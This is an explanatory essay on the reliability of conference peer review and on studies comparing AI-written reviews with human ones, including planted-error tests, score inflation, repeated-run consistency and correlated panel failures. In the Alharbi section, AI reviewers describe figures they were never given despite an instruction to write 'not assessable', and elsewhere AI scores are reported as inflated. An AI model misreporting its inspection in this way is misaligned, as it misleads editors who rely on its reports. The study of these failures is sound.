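The last column comes from a simulation; no second committee judged these papers. The simulated conference accepts the 32% of papers with the highest mean rating, so a random draw would reproduce 32% of the list. At the real ICLR, area chairs decide after discussion and consider more than the scores.

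In the simulation, the share of accepted papers that belonged in the top 32% by quality fell by 5.4 percentage points between 2026 and 2027. Most of that drop came from fewer reviews and a coarser rating scale, rather than from how well reviewers judged. The average paper had 3.1 reviews in 2027, down from 3.9, and ICLR moved from six rating levels to four. Arbuzov and colleagues changed one factor at a time and found that the lower correlation accounts for 0.7 points of the drop, the missing reviews for 2.5 to 3.1 and the coarser scale for 1.6 to 2.2. With three reviews on four levels, about a fifth of papers tie at exactly the cutoff, and the simulation chooses among them at random. The review count is from 6 November 2026, and reviews that arrived later would reduce the loss from missing reviews.

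The slower decline before 2027 is harder to explain. The 2023 ratings are a useful baseline because they date from early November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT's release. The correlation then fell as AI use spread, but submissions were also rising sharply, and Arbuzov and colleagues did not test whether AI caused any of the decline.

Reliability fell between 2023 and 2025, when the rating scale stayed the same, because ratings differed less from paper to paper. Reviewers of the same paper disagreed slightly less (the variance of their ratings went from 2.27 to 2.05), but the differences between papers shrank much more, from a variance of 0.73 to 0.49. This was largely because reviewers gave fewer high scores. Ratings of 8, a clear accept, fell from 12.0% to 7.8% of the total. An influx of middling papers would produce this pattern, but so would reviewers who had grown reluctant to give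 an 8, perhaps because an AI had suggested a safe 6. We can't tell from the ratings alone which explanation is right.

The decline also depends on which ratings one uses. Agreement in the final ratings shows no trend between 2018 and 2025, so an institution that kept only those ratings would not have seen the decline.

### Why agreement after discussion may not mean accuracy

Reviewers agree more in their final ratings than in their first-round ratings because they change their scores after reading the authors' replies and each other's reviews. At ICLR 2025, the correlation between two reviewers' ratings of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 among papers that stayed in the process. This increase doesn't by itself show that the discussion corrected mistakes.

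Reviewers raised 30% of the ratings and lowered 1.5%, and those whose initial ratings were well below their colleagues' were the most likely to change them. If the one reviewer who spotted the untuned baseline in the earlier example gives way and raises their rating from 2 to 4, the panel agrees more closely but has nearly lost its only correct judgement.

Arbuzov and colleagues simulated what would happen if all the score changes were of this kind. They changed each simulated rating the way real reviewers had changed theirs from similar starting positions, but added no new information about the papers. For 2025, the correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.26, while the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. So scores can move much closer together while the selection gets worse.

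Real discussions may do better than this, since reviewers can learn from the authors' replies. Arbuzov and colleagues cite an analysis by Louis and colleagues in which reviewers raised 27.0% of their scores when authors had replied and 2.7% when authors had not. Authors argue only in favour of their paper, so reviewers who honestly changed their minds would also mostly raise their scores.

A better test is whether discussion brings separate committees' scores closer together, as it should if each committee comes to judge the paper more accurately. At NeurIPS in 2021, the correlation between the committees' mean scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after. The authors' uneven replies to reviewers may have hidden some improvement, but a study of 65 medical grant proposals, also cited by Arbuzov and colleagues, found that two panels agreed no better after discussion than before.

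Independent committees can agree and still be wrong, so Cortes and Lawrence compared the 2014 scores with how often other researchers had cited each paper seven years later. They found no significant correlation among accepted papers (0.05) and a weak one among rejected papers (0.22). Citations are a crude measure of quality, and the narrow range of scores among accepted papers makes any correlation harder to detect. Still, the reviewers seem to have been better at recognising weak papers than at ranking strong ones.

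### How many planted errors reviewers find

Researchers can test how well reviewers detect errors by planting known ones in a paper. Godlee and colleagues (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer-Review of Blinding Reviewers*, took a paper that a medical journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. According to *The Peer Review Process*, none found more than five. Hiding the authors' names and asking reviewers to sign their reports made no difference to the number found.

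*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. Each reviewer received three papers in turn, with nine major errors in each. They found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training some of the reviewers after the first paper had only a slight effect. A Cochrane review of ten studies on training reviewers reached a similar conclusion.

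A panel of reviewers finds more errors than a single reviewer. If each reviewer has a 29% chance of finding any given error, as on the first of these papers, and their misses are unrelated, three reviewers together find about 64% of the errors (1 − 0.71³). The true figure is probably lower because some errors are much easier to spot than others, so reviewers tend to find the same ones. Schroter and colleagues report that biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments, was the error reviewers caught most often in all three papers.

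These counts may understate what reviewers noticed, because someone who finds two fatal flaws can recommend rejection without mentioning the other seven, and the journal loses little. But the reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did, and fewer than 40% of them identified the biased randomisation. The rest gave the journal a favourable or lukewarm opinion after missing a basic flaw.

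The worst result comes from machine learning. A presentation by Nihar Shah on the NeurIPS website describes a test at a leading AI conference between 2022 and 2024. The researchers wrote a paper and made three variants, each with one major error in a key contribution, placed in the main text where reviewers could be expected to look. They collected 79 reviews through the conference's normal process. Only one of the 79 identified the flaw, as Kim and colleagues report, while the AI model GPT-4 could find some of the flaws. At the rate of the *BMJ* reviewers, more than 20 would have caught it. All the variants came from a single paper, and Shah warns against generalising from it, so the result shows that reviewers can almost all miss a serious error, but not how often this happens.

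## Comparing AI-written reviews with human ones

An institution that discovers an AI-written review can't assume a human would have written a better one. Human reviewers miss most planted errors and often disagree with each other. The best current models can probably write comments at least as useful as a good human reviewer's, but the models' scores are a much poorer guide to which papers deserve acceptance. Published studies seem to contradict each other, but some tested comments and others tested scores, and the oldest models they used are about two years older than the newest.

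### Paid experts against Claude

The strongest evidence for AI reviews comes from a Harvard University study, *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026). It compares AI reviews with 134 human reviews of 124 manuscripts from rapidPeer, a service that gives academics comments on a draft before they send it to a journal. Specialists in the field choose the reviewers, who earn a good fee, read the whole manuscript and write at least one and a half to two pages. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high. Because rapidPeer's reviewers are paid and have time to be thorough, their reviews are a harder standard for AI to match than those of an ordinary conference.

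Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript under two conditions. In one, it had the human reviewers' instructions and no tools. In the other, it had a custom prompt and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then judged which review in each pair was better. It compared each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 picked it both times.

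*Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the AI reviews with web access won 132 of the 134 pairs and that the other two pairs had no consistent winner. King and Worthington also had GPT-5.5 compare the reviews in seven areas, such as methods, framing and sources, and the AI review ranked higher in at least 87% of pairs in each area. GPT-5.5 made its overall ranking without seeing the manuscripts. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that when GPT-5.5 did have the manuscripts, it still ranked the AI review higher in at least 132 pairs.

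An AI judge may prefer AI reviews because of their prose style. King and Worthington tested for this by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style, and Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, notes that the AI reviews kept their advantage. They also kept it among reviews of similar length. Three former journal editors judged ten pairs each, without knowing that an AI had written one review in each pair, and chose the AI review 26 times out of 30. With so few judgements, the true rate could be from about 70% to 95%. The editors had not read the manuscripts, so they could tell whether a criticism sounded useful but had little way of knowing whether it was right.

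The count of factual errors is therefore more informative than the preferences. King and Worthington checked claims in the human reviews, and in the AI reviews written without web access, against the manuscripts. They counted a claim as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it. According to EconoTimes, 57 of 1,039 checks on AI claims found an error (5.5%), compared with 152 of 956 on human claims (15.9%). The count measures how accurately a review describes a paper, but it doesn't include flaws the review missed, which can do more damage than false statements.

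*Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) collects the weaknesses critics have found in the study. They say that nearly all the manuscripts were quantitative, that an AI produced the categories for comparing reviews and nobody checked them against human-made ones, and that the editors may not have been experts on the papers' subjects. These objections limit how far the result applies to other fields and weaken the category scores, but they don't explain why human reviewers made almost three times as many factual errors. Erz accepts that AI models are excellent at reviewing papers and has used them on his own drafts for years.

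King and Worthington did not test whether the comments improved papers, or what would happen if a whole field switched to AI reviews. They also disclosed a conflict of interest because they created and run rapidPeer, though a finding that AI beats rapidPeer's reviewers does little to promote the service.

### What scientists made of AI comments

The largest trial so far took place at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Biswas and colleagues (2026) added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review. The area chairs and senior committee members who decided on the papers could read the AI review (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026, *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*).

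In the survey that followed, summarised by Baumann and colleagues, participants preferred the AI reviews on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors and raising points that nobody had considered. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. Everyone knew which reviews came from the AI, so opinions about AI in general may have influenced the answers. The pilot is a useful contrast to concealed delegation because it added an AI review to the human ones, and the chairs knew which review came from the AI.

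*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a more careful test, in which 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* journals. They rated whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human reviewer, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. About a quarter of the AI criticisms resembled nothing in the human reviews.

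The same study measured how well an AI could stand in for a missing reviewer. One AI review contained 27.1% of the points that a given human reviewer had raised, compared with 25.8% for a second human's review. On this measure, an AI review replaces a missing human review at least as well as another human's review does. According to the project's page at CMU (Carnegie Mellon University), one of the models, GPT-5.2, matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers.

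The study with 45 scientists and the Harvard audit seem to disagree about accuracy. AI made more errors than the best human in the first, but about a third as many as paid experts in the second. The Harvard audit used Claude Opus 4.8, which is newer than GPT-5.2, and this may account for some of the difference. The two studies also defined an error differently. An expert can recognise a bad criticism even when nothing in the manuscript contradicts it, such as a request for an extra experiment that everyone in the field knows to be uninformative. The Harvard audit would not have counted that request as an error.

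Smaller comparisons at journals also conflict. King and Worthington cite one on 119 *BMJ Open* articles, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another, two editors at a cardiology journal rated reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing who had written each review, and gave Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini higher marks than the human reviewers on five of seven criteria.

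### Finding planted errors

Planted errors are a better test of what a review misses. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) reports the most pessimistic results. Alharbi used 165 submissions to ICLR 2026, inserted 145 errors into 55 of them, and checked that a reader could detect each error. In one paper, the abstract claimed a speed-up of 2.5 times while the results still gave 2.25.

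The AI reviewers found 12.1% of the errors. An added instruction to cross-check the numbers and figures raised this to 22.2%. Under the ordinary prompt, neither model noticed any of the sentences that reversed a trend, such as a claim that accuracy falls with depth when the tables showed it rising. Half of the reviews that models wrote from the text alone described figures that Alharbi had not supplied, although the models had been instructed to write "not assessable" in that case. An area chair who read such a review would think that somebody had inspected the evidence.

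This audit tested Pixtral-Large and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which date from late 2024 and early 2025. Alharbi concludes that "current" models are unsuitable for scoring or screening papers, but the experiment can't establish that for models released since. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, tested four models that were current in October 2026, two proprietary and two with downloadable weights. Hamroun planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each of 200 articles from 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The weakest model found 17.0% of the flaws and the strongest 60.5%.

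| Who reviewed | What the researchers planted | Share found per review |
|---|---|---|
| People, for a medical journal (Godlee and colleagues) | Eight weaknesses in one paper | 25% |
| People, for the *BMJ* (Schroter and colleagues) | Nine major errors in each of three papers | 29% to 33% |
| People, at an AI conference, 2022 to 2024 | One major error in each of three variants of a paper | 1 review in 79 |
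| Two older AI models (Alharbi) | 145 contradictions across 55 papers | 12%, or 22% with an instruction to verify |
| Four AI models from 2026 (Hamroun) | One flaw in each of 200 articles | 17% to 61%, depending on the model |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because an altered number in an abstract and a biased randomisation are different kinds of error, and no study gave the same doctored papers to people and to current models. Still, the best model caught errors at about twice the rate of the *BMJ* reviewers, and the worst model's rate was well below theirs. An institution whose reviewers conceal their use of AI doesn't know which model they used, so it cannot tell whether their reviews now catch more or fewer errors.

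### Why AI scores run high

AI reviewers have tended to give generous scores. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that ICLR 2026 reviews classed as AI-generated by Pangram's detector gave papers scores a full point higher on average than human reviews did. As with Emi's similar finding, the cause could be that the people who used AI were more lenient, rather than the models. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers give the same papers to an AI directly.

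| AI reviewer | Papers | Mean AI score (out of 10) | Mean human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large (Alharbi) | 165 from ICLR 2026 | 7.0 to 8.1, by group of papers | 3.4 for clear rejects, 6.8 for clear accepts |
| GPT-5.1 (Baumann and colleagues) | 60 from ICLR 2026 | 7.3 | 4.3 |
| A Claude model (Baumann and colleagues) | The same 60 | 6.1 | 4.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Leysen and colleagues) | 150 from ICLR 2027 | 8.1 | No score on this scale |
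| Gemini 4 Argon (Leysen and colleagues) | 147 of the same 150 | 6.6 | No score on this scale |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Leysen and colleagues) | The same 150 | 4.3 | No score on this scale |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Leysen and colleagues) | The same 150 | 4.0 | No score on this scale |

The last four rows show that inflation depends on the model. When asked for only a rating in late 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash rated 96% of the papers a weak accept or better, while Claude Haiku 5.5 did so for 7%. A paper's chances of acceptance could therefore depend on which AI product its reviewer uses.

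Inflated AI scores do harm when only some papers get AI reviews. On a paper with four reviewers, one AI review that is two points too high raises the average by half a point, and the paper moves past competitors whose reviewers did the work themselves. If an AI reviewed every paper and added the same two points to each, the conference could raise its acceptance threshold to compensate. When only some reviews are inflated, the conference can't correct the scores unless it knows which reviews came from an AI.

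Raising the threshold would not have helped with Alharbi's models, because they barely distinguished good papers from bad ones. Working from the text alone, they gave every group of papers, from clear rejects to clear accepts, a mean score between 7.0 and 7.2. The newer GPT and Claude reviewers in Baumann and colleagues' experiment did a little better, and their scores correlated with the human scores at 0.15. For comparison, the correlation between two human readings of a paper at the same conference was only about 0.20.

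AI scores also respond too much to style and too little to substance. Baumann and colleagues had an AI rewrite papers without improving the science, and the AI reviewers' scores rose by 0.45 points. In *PaperAnchor* (2026), a Claude Opus model estimated where each paper ranked among all submissions, on a scale from 0 to 100. Five planted wrong numbers lowered the estimate by only 3.3 points on average, while two reviews of the same clean paper differed by 2.0. Human reviewers could also miss plausible wrong numbers. But removing each paper's evidence lowered the estimate by only 6.3 points, and a reviewer who noticed it was missing should have lowered the estimate much more.

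### Repeating the same review

*56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes a University of Auckland study that tested whether AI models give the same paper the same score each time. Yang and colleagues, who published the study in October 2026, had the models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each. The most consistent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, gave identical scores in all ten runs for 56.5% of the papers. Two other OpenAI models did so for just over 30%. Voss regards this inconsistency as a failure to meet the most basic requirement for a reviewer.

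The test is strict because a single different score in ten counts as a failure. A model that gave its usual score 94.5% of the time on every paper would pass for only 57% of papers (0.945¹⁰). The differences were also small, with all ten scores within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model.

Human reviewers' ratings of a paper vary more than the ratings the tested AI models give when they repeat a review. In 2025, ICLR reviewers' ratings of the same paper had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. *Style over Substance?* (2026) repeated AI reviews of ten papers ten times each and found a standard deviation of about 0.5 points for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 1.24 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The comparison somewhat favors the AI, because it sets one model's repeated ratings against ratings from different people. The same test can't be run on a person,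 who would remember their earlier reviews.

Consistent scores are reliable but not necessarily valid. A model that gave every paper an 8 would pass the Auckland test perfectly and be useless to an area chair. Failing to distinguish between papers is a more serious problem than random variation, because an institution can average out the variation by running the model several times.

### What changed when ICML banned AI

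The comparisons so far are between reviews written entirely by AI and reviews written entirely by humans. Many reviewers who use AI do something in between, and ICML 2026 tested how banning AI use affects real decisions. For 16,877 papers, the authors had agreed to review under the permissive policy. Kim and colleagues switched a random tenth of these papers to the conservative policy, which bans AI, and left the rest under the permissive one.

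| | Switched to the ban | Left under the permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Mean score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Mean reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Mean review length, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |
| Area chairs' rating of review quality (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 |

Chance could easily account for the differences in acceptance, score and confidence. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly better. Both differences are too large to be chance.

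In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,008 willing reviewers to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. Across the 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group, the two groups' scores for the same paper differed by an average of 0.002 points (95% confidence interval −0.067 to +0.071). The permissive group again wrote longer reviews, by 199 characters, but this time area chairs rated the two groups' reviews the same.

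Both experiments compare rules that many reviewers did not follow. Pangram classified 58.8% of reviews as written without AI for papers switched to the ban, and 37.0% for papers that were not switched. So AI probably played some part in about four in ten reviews under the ban. Papers under the permissive policy could also have reviewers who were subject to the ban. The experiment therefore compares some AI involvement with more of it, which would make any effect of AI on scores look smaller than it is.

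A rough calculation can undo the dilution. The test statistic that Kim and colleagues report implies that scores were about 0.014 points higher under the permissive policy, with a 95% interval from about −0.02 to +0.05. The share of reviews with AI involvement was higher by 21.8 percentage points, or 0.218. If those extra AI-involved reviews caused the whole difference in scores, then:

effect of AI involvement on a review's score ≈ 0.014 / 0.218 ≈ 0.06

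Dividing the ends of the interval by 0.218 in the same way gives a range of roughly −0.1 to +0.2 points on ICML's six-point scale. The kind of AI involvement that the rule changed therefore had little or no effect on the average score.

This estimate assumes that the rule affected scores only by changing how much reviewers used AI, and not, for instance, by making them more careful because they expected checks. It also assumes that Pangram measured the gap correctly, from only a few hundred reviews. Sampling error alone could put the true gap as low as 12 points, which would widen the range to between −0.2 and +0.4. But Pangram misses most light polishing, so the true gap may be larger and the effect smaller. The second experiment's range is much wider, about −0.5 to +0.6, because its gap was only 13 points.

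The estimate also covers only reviewers who change their behaviour when the rule changes. Someone who pastes in complete AI reviews regardless of the rule contributes nothing to the difference between the groups. This may be why ICML's result looks so different from the full-point gap between AI-written and human reviews at ICLR. A full point at ICLR corresponds to about half a point on ICML's narrower scale, and half a point lies outside even the wider range. Reviewers who take up AI because a rule permits it probably use it mostly for polishing and understanding and still choose the score themselves, whereas reviewers who delegate the verdict pass on the model's score.

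Equal averages don't show that the two rules led to equally good decisions either. AI might help some reviewers catch a fatal flaw and lead others to overlook one, so the acceptance rate could stay the same while different papers got in. To detect that, a conference would need an independent measure of which papers deserved acceptance.

### Whose scores predict the decision?

Baumann and colleagues tried to compare the value of human and AI scores by checking them against ICLR 2026's decisions. They took 8,015 papers that had at least one human review and at least one that Pangram classed as AI-generated, and averaged each paper's human and AI scores separately. They then calculated how often a randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average than a randomly chosen rejected one. Chance would give 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. The result was 0.82 for human scores and 0.71 for AI scores.

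The finding is partly circular. Area chairs read these reviews before making their decisions, so the scores influenced the decisions they are supposed to predict. If chairs recognised the AI reviews and gave them less weight, the AI scores would predict decisions less well even if they were more accurate assessments of the papers. Most of these papers probably also had more human reviews than AI ones, which would make the average human score less variable.

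Wei and colleagues kept the decision-maker constant by having nine AI models decide on each paper from either AI reviews or the original human ones. Their study, described in Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), covered 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. All nine models contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read human reviews. Using AI models to decide removes any prejudice that human chairs have against AI text, but the comparison is still circular because the conferences had based their decisions on the same human reviews.

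These results show that replacing human reviews with AI ones would change which papers are accepted, but not whether the new selection would be worse. To find out, researchers would have to compare reviews with something the reviewers did not influence, such as planted errors or later attempts to replicate the work.

### Helping authors and deciding what to publish

These studies conflict much less if we separate the two jobs of a review. King and Worthington tested how well reviews help authors, and rapidPeer tells its reviewers not to concentrate on whether a paper suits a particular journal. When a review is meant to help the author, a false or trivial comment wastes a few minutes of the author's time, and one good comment can save the paper. AI reviews are also cheap enough to use on every draft. Leysen and colleagues paid about six cents per review, although many of the reviews consisted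 only of ratings.

An editor needs to know which papers are better than others, and a long list of correct criticisms may not help with that. Hamroun's models recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of their reviews, although every article had already passed review at a leading journal. Some of this severity may be justified, since leading journals do publish flawed papers. But the rate ranged from 17.5% for one model to 100% for another. The model with the 100% rate may have given useful comments on all 200 articles, but its verdict was the same for every one, so it would not have helped an editor choose between them.

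Deciding what to publish also means judging what matters. Abdulhai and colleagues found that AI-generated reviews at ICLR 2026 gave less weight than human ones to a paper's clarity and significance, and more to its reproducibility and scalability. If enough reviewers delegate to AI, a conference may start to select for different qualities without anyone having chosen to. Turner would let AI do more of the work of improving papers, but thinks an accountable person has to decide whether a sound paper is important enough to publish. The computer scientist James Zou takes a similar view in Stanford HAI's *AI’s Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026), which describes AI as good at spotting gaps but people as still necessary for judgement calls.

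### Longer reviews look better

Almost all comparisons of reviews rely on someone's judgment of their quality, and length affects that judgment. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at NeurIPS 2022 in which Goldberg and colleagues lengthened reviews without adding useful information, and evaluators rated the longer versions higher. At ICML 2026, an extra 1,000 characters was associated with a quality rating 0.20 points higher. Reviews under the permissive policy were 250 characters longer and rated 0.08 points higher. At that rate, length would account for 0.05 points of the difference. When Kim and colleagues adjusted for length directly, the difference fell by half, to 0.04. Longer reviews often contain more, so the link between length and ratings probably reflects some real differences in quality.

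Fluency can mislead in the same way. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) warns that overall quality scores can be too high for AI reviews that read well but are generic or have little basis in the manuscript. In response to this warning, King and Worthington tried to rule out the problem by counting errors and comparing reviews of similar length. Few other studies have done as much.

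This problem affects any institution that grades its judges. An AI can turn brief notes into a long review in seconds, and a supervisor who rates reviews by general impression will tend to reward the reviewer who does this. Supervisors could instead check two or three of a review's claims against the work being reviewed. This takes longer than giving an overall mark, but reviewers can't raise their score by padding.

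## Working out what a panel loses when its members use the same AI

Three reviewers who consult the same AI will tend to miss the same things, so the AI can make a panel worse even if it writes a better review than anyone on the panel. The damage from these shared errors depends mainly on how many reviewers delegate and whether a single objection can stop a paper.

### Why backups fail together

A reactor may have two cooling pumps so that one can take over if the other breaks. The second pump is little help if a flood stops both, or if one technician fitted both with the same faulty seal. Engineers call this common-cause failure. In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen warn that it can cancel the benefit of redundancy. They date the first guidance on modelling it to a 1975 US reactor safety study.

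The simplest way to calculate this loss is the beta-factor model, in which β is the share of a component's failures that have a shared cause. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page of engineering software documentation, describes the assumption that a component fails either alone or along with every other component in its group. Suppose each of two pumps fails once in 100 attempts to start. If the failures are unrelated, both pumps fail once in 10,000 attempts. If β is 10%, a shared cause stops both about once in 1,000 attempts, so the backup makes a total failure about ten times rarer instead of a hundred. The model is crude, but the NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook from the US nuclear regulator, still includes it. To find components at risk of failing together, the NRC looks for ones that are alike in their mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. Three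 reviewers who give the same paper to the same chatbot would meet that description.

People can also fail together without sharing any equipment. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested a scheme for making software safer by running several independently written programs and going with the majority. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to the same specification for deciding from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program passed an acceptance test and then ran on a million more cases, and even the worst was right 99% of the time. If failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed on the same case about 126 times, given their individual failure rates. This happened 1,255 times, and eight programs failed at once on two of the cases.

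About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, although the students had been told not to discuss the work, and programs from different universities shared some of the same failures. For example, more than one programmer forgot one of the ways three points can lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suspect that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They conclude only that using several programs may help less than the theory predicts, and they tested a single small problem. Their result suggests that unaided reviewers on a panel aren't fully independent either, so it would be unfair to compare AI-assisted panels with a human panel that is assumed to be.

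### Three reviewers and one AI

Starting with independent reviewers is still easiest, and we can correct for the simplification afterwards. Three independent reviewers who each miss a flaw 30% of the time, as in the earlier example, all miss it 2.7% of the time. If all three instead adopt the answer of an AI that misses the flaw only 20% of the time, each becomes a better judge, but the panel misses the flaw 20% of the time, over seven times as often as before.

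In practice some reviewers delegate and others don't. Call the chance that a reviewer delegates d, the chance that a person misses the flaw h, and the chance that the AI misses it a. If the AI misses the flaw, so does every reviewer who delegated, along with some of those who did their own reading. If the AI finds it, only people who did their own reading can miss it. The chance that all three miss it is therefore:

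a × [d + (1 − d)h]³ + (1 − a) × [(1 − d)h]³

If each reviewer delegates half the time, this is 0.2 × 0.65³ + 0.8 × 0.15³, or about 5.8%. That is an average, and the figure differs greatly between panels with one delegating reviewer and panels with three.

| Reviewers who delegate | All three miss the flaw | At least two miss the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 21.6% |
| One | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| Two | 6.0% | 20.0% |
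| Three | 20.0% | 20.0% |

One delegating reviewer improves the panel, because the AI is more accurate than the person it replaces and nobody else is relying on it. The harm begins when a second reviewer also delegates. With these numbers, panels miss the flaw slightly less often than they would without AI as long as each reviewer's chance of delegating is below about 17%. Pangram's detector classed 21% of all ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-written, and Sem-Detect put the share at 5% in a smaller sample. At those rates, by the formula, panels would miss the flaw 2.9% and 2.6% of the time, compared with 2.7% without AI. Wholesale delegation at the rates measured so far would therefore do little harm in this example, but the harm grows quickly as more reviewers delegate.

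Because reviewers hide their delegation, one who delegates doesn't know whether two colleagues have done the same, and the area chair can't arrange for exactly one AI opinion per paper. A chair who wants an AI opinion would do better to add it openly to three human reviews. All four would then miss the flaw only 0.5% of the time.

Full delegation would do no harm only if the AI missed the flaw no more often than h³, which is 2.7% here, or about one-eleventh as often as one person does. If each reviewer delegates half the time, the break-even miss rate is 8.7%. The AI can be much less reliable when people are poor judges, so independence is worth most to an institution whose judges are already good. Three independent reviewers as good as the *BMJ*'s would all miss a given planted error about 36% of the time, and the best model in Hamroun's test missed 39.5%. A panel that relied entirely on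 that model would do only slightly worse than the three reviewers, and a panel in which one or two people used it would do better than them. This is only a rough comparison, because the two studies planted different kinds of error.

The right-hand column of the table shows a panel that decides by majority vote. Three independent people fail 21.6% of the time under that rule, so full delegation to the AI would be a small improvement. ICML tells area chairs to work from the content of the reviews, so one well-argued objection can decide the outcome, and the middle column is the better guide. An institution that only counts votes loses much less when its panelists share an AI, because it was already ignoring most of what a lone dissenter could tell it.

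Letting one objection decide the outcome also has a drawback, because that objection may be mistaken. If three independent reviewers each raise a mistaken objection to 10% of papers, about 27% of papers will receive at least one. If all three rely on the same AI, with the same error rate, only 10% will, but all three reviewers will make the same mistaken objection, and the chair will have little reason to doubt it.

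### How many judges the panel is worth

The classic argument for voting is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) explains that if voters are each better than chance and vote independently, the accuracy of a majority vote rises toward 100% as the group grows. If independent judges are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three judges and 90% with nine. If all nine copy one source that is right 70% of the time, the majority is also right 70% of the time.

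Most panels fall somewhere between these extremes. The effective number of judges is how many independent judges would give as much information as the panel one has. Suppose that k judges make errors of equal variance, set to 1, and that the correlation between any two judges' errors is r. The variance of their average error is (1 + (k − 1)r) / k. For n independent judges it would be 1/n. Setting the two equal gives:

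n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For three judges, a correlation of 0 gives 3 effective judges, 0.2 gives 2.1, 0.5 gives 1.5 and 1 gives 1. Adding more judges cannot raise n above 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.5 a hundred judges are worth less than two independent ones. Here r measures agreement in mistakes. The Spearman-Brown formula uses similar arithmetic, but its r measures agreement in scores, some of which is welcome because it comes from the quality of the paper.

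Kohli applied the formula to nine AI models from seven developers. The models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for nine independent judges of the same quality. All nine were wrong on the same 51 of the 1,000 items.

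Kohli estimates that comparable human panels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 judges. That comparison favours people, because the study defined the right answer as whatever most people said. However, the nine AI models did no better on a second task with fixed right answers, where they were worth 2.0 judges. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and reviewing a paper is a much more open-ended task than classifying sentences, so the exact figures may not apply to peer review.

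The formula can also understate how often all the judges miss the same flaw, because it compares them only in pairs. Suppose there are four equally common types of flaw. All three judges miss the first type, and each judge also misses a different one of the other three. Every judge then misses half the flaws, and any two judges miss the same flaw a quarter of the time, just as independent judges would. The correlation is zero, so the formula gives three effective judges. But all three judges miss 25% of the flaws, twice the 12.5% expected from independent judges.

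Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found such a gap in practice. All 67 models tested on a mathematics benchmark were wrong on the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), about 2.5 times the rate that the correlations between pairs of models would predict. With so few problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Still, an institution that wants to know how often its whole panel fails should count those cases directly.

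### Human blind spots, repeated runs and mixed models

The three-reviewer example assumed that people's errors were unrelated, which made people look better than they are. The beta-factor model can correct this. Suppose a tenth of each person's misses come from a blind spot that the whole field shares. Then nobody notices the flaw in 3% of cases. In the other 97%, each reviewer misses it independently 27.8% of the time, which keeps the individual miss rate at 30%. The panel then misses the flaw 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.278³ of the time, or 5.1%, nearly double the original 2.7%. If reviewers share a third of their misses, the figure is 11%. They would have to share about two-thirds of their misses before the human panel did as badly as the one that relies on the AI.

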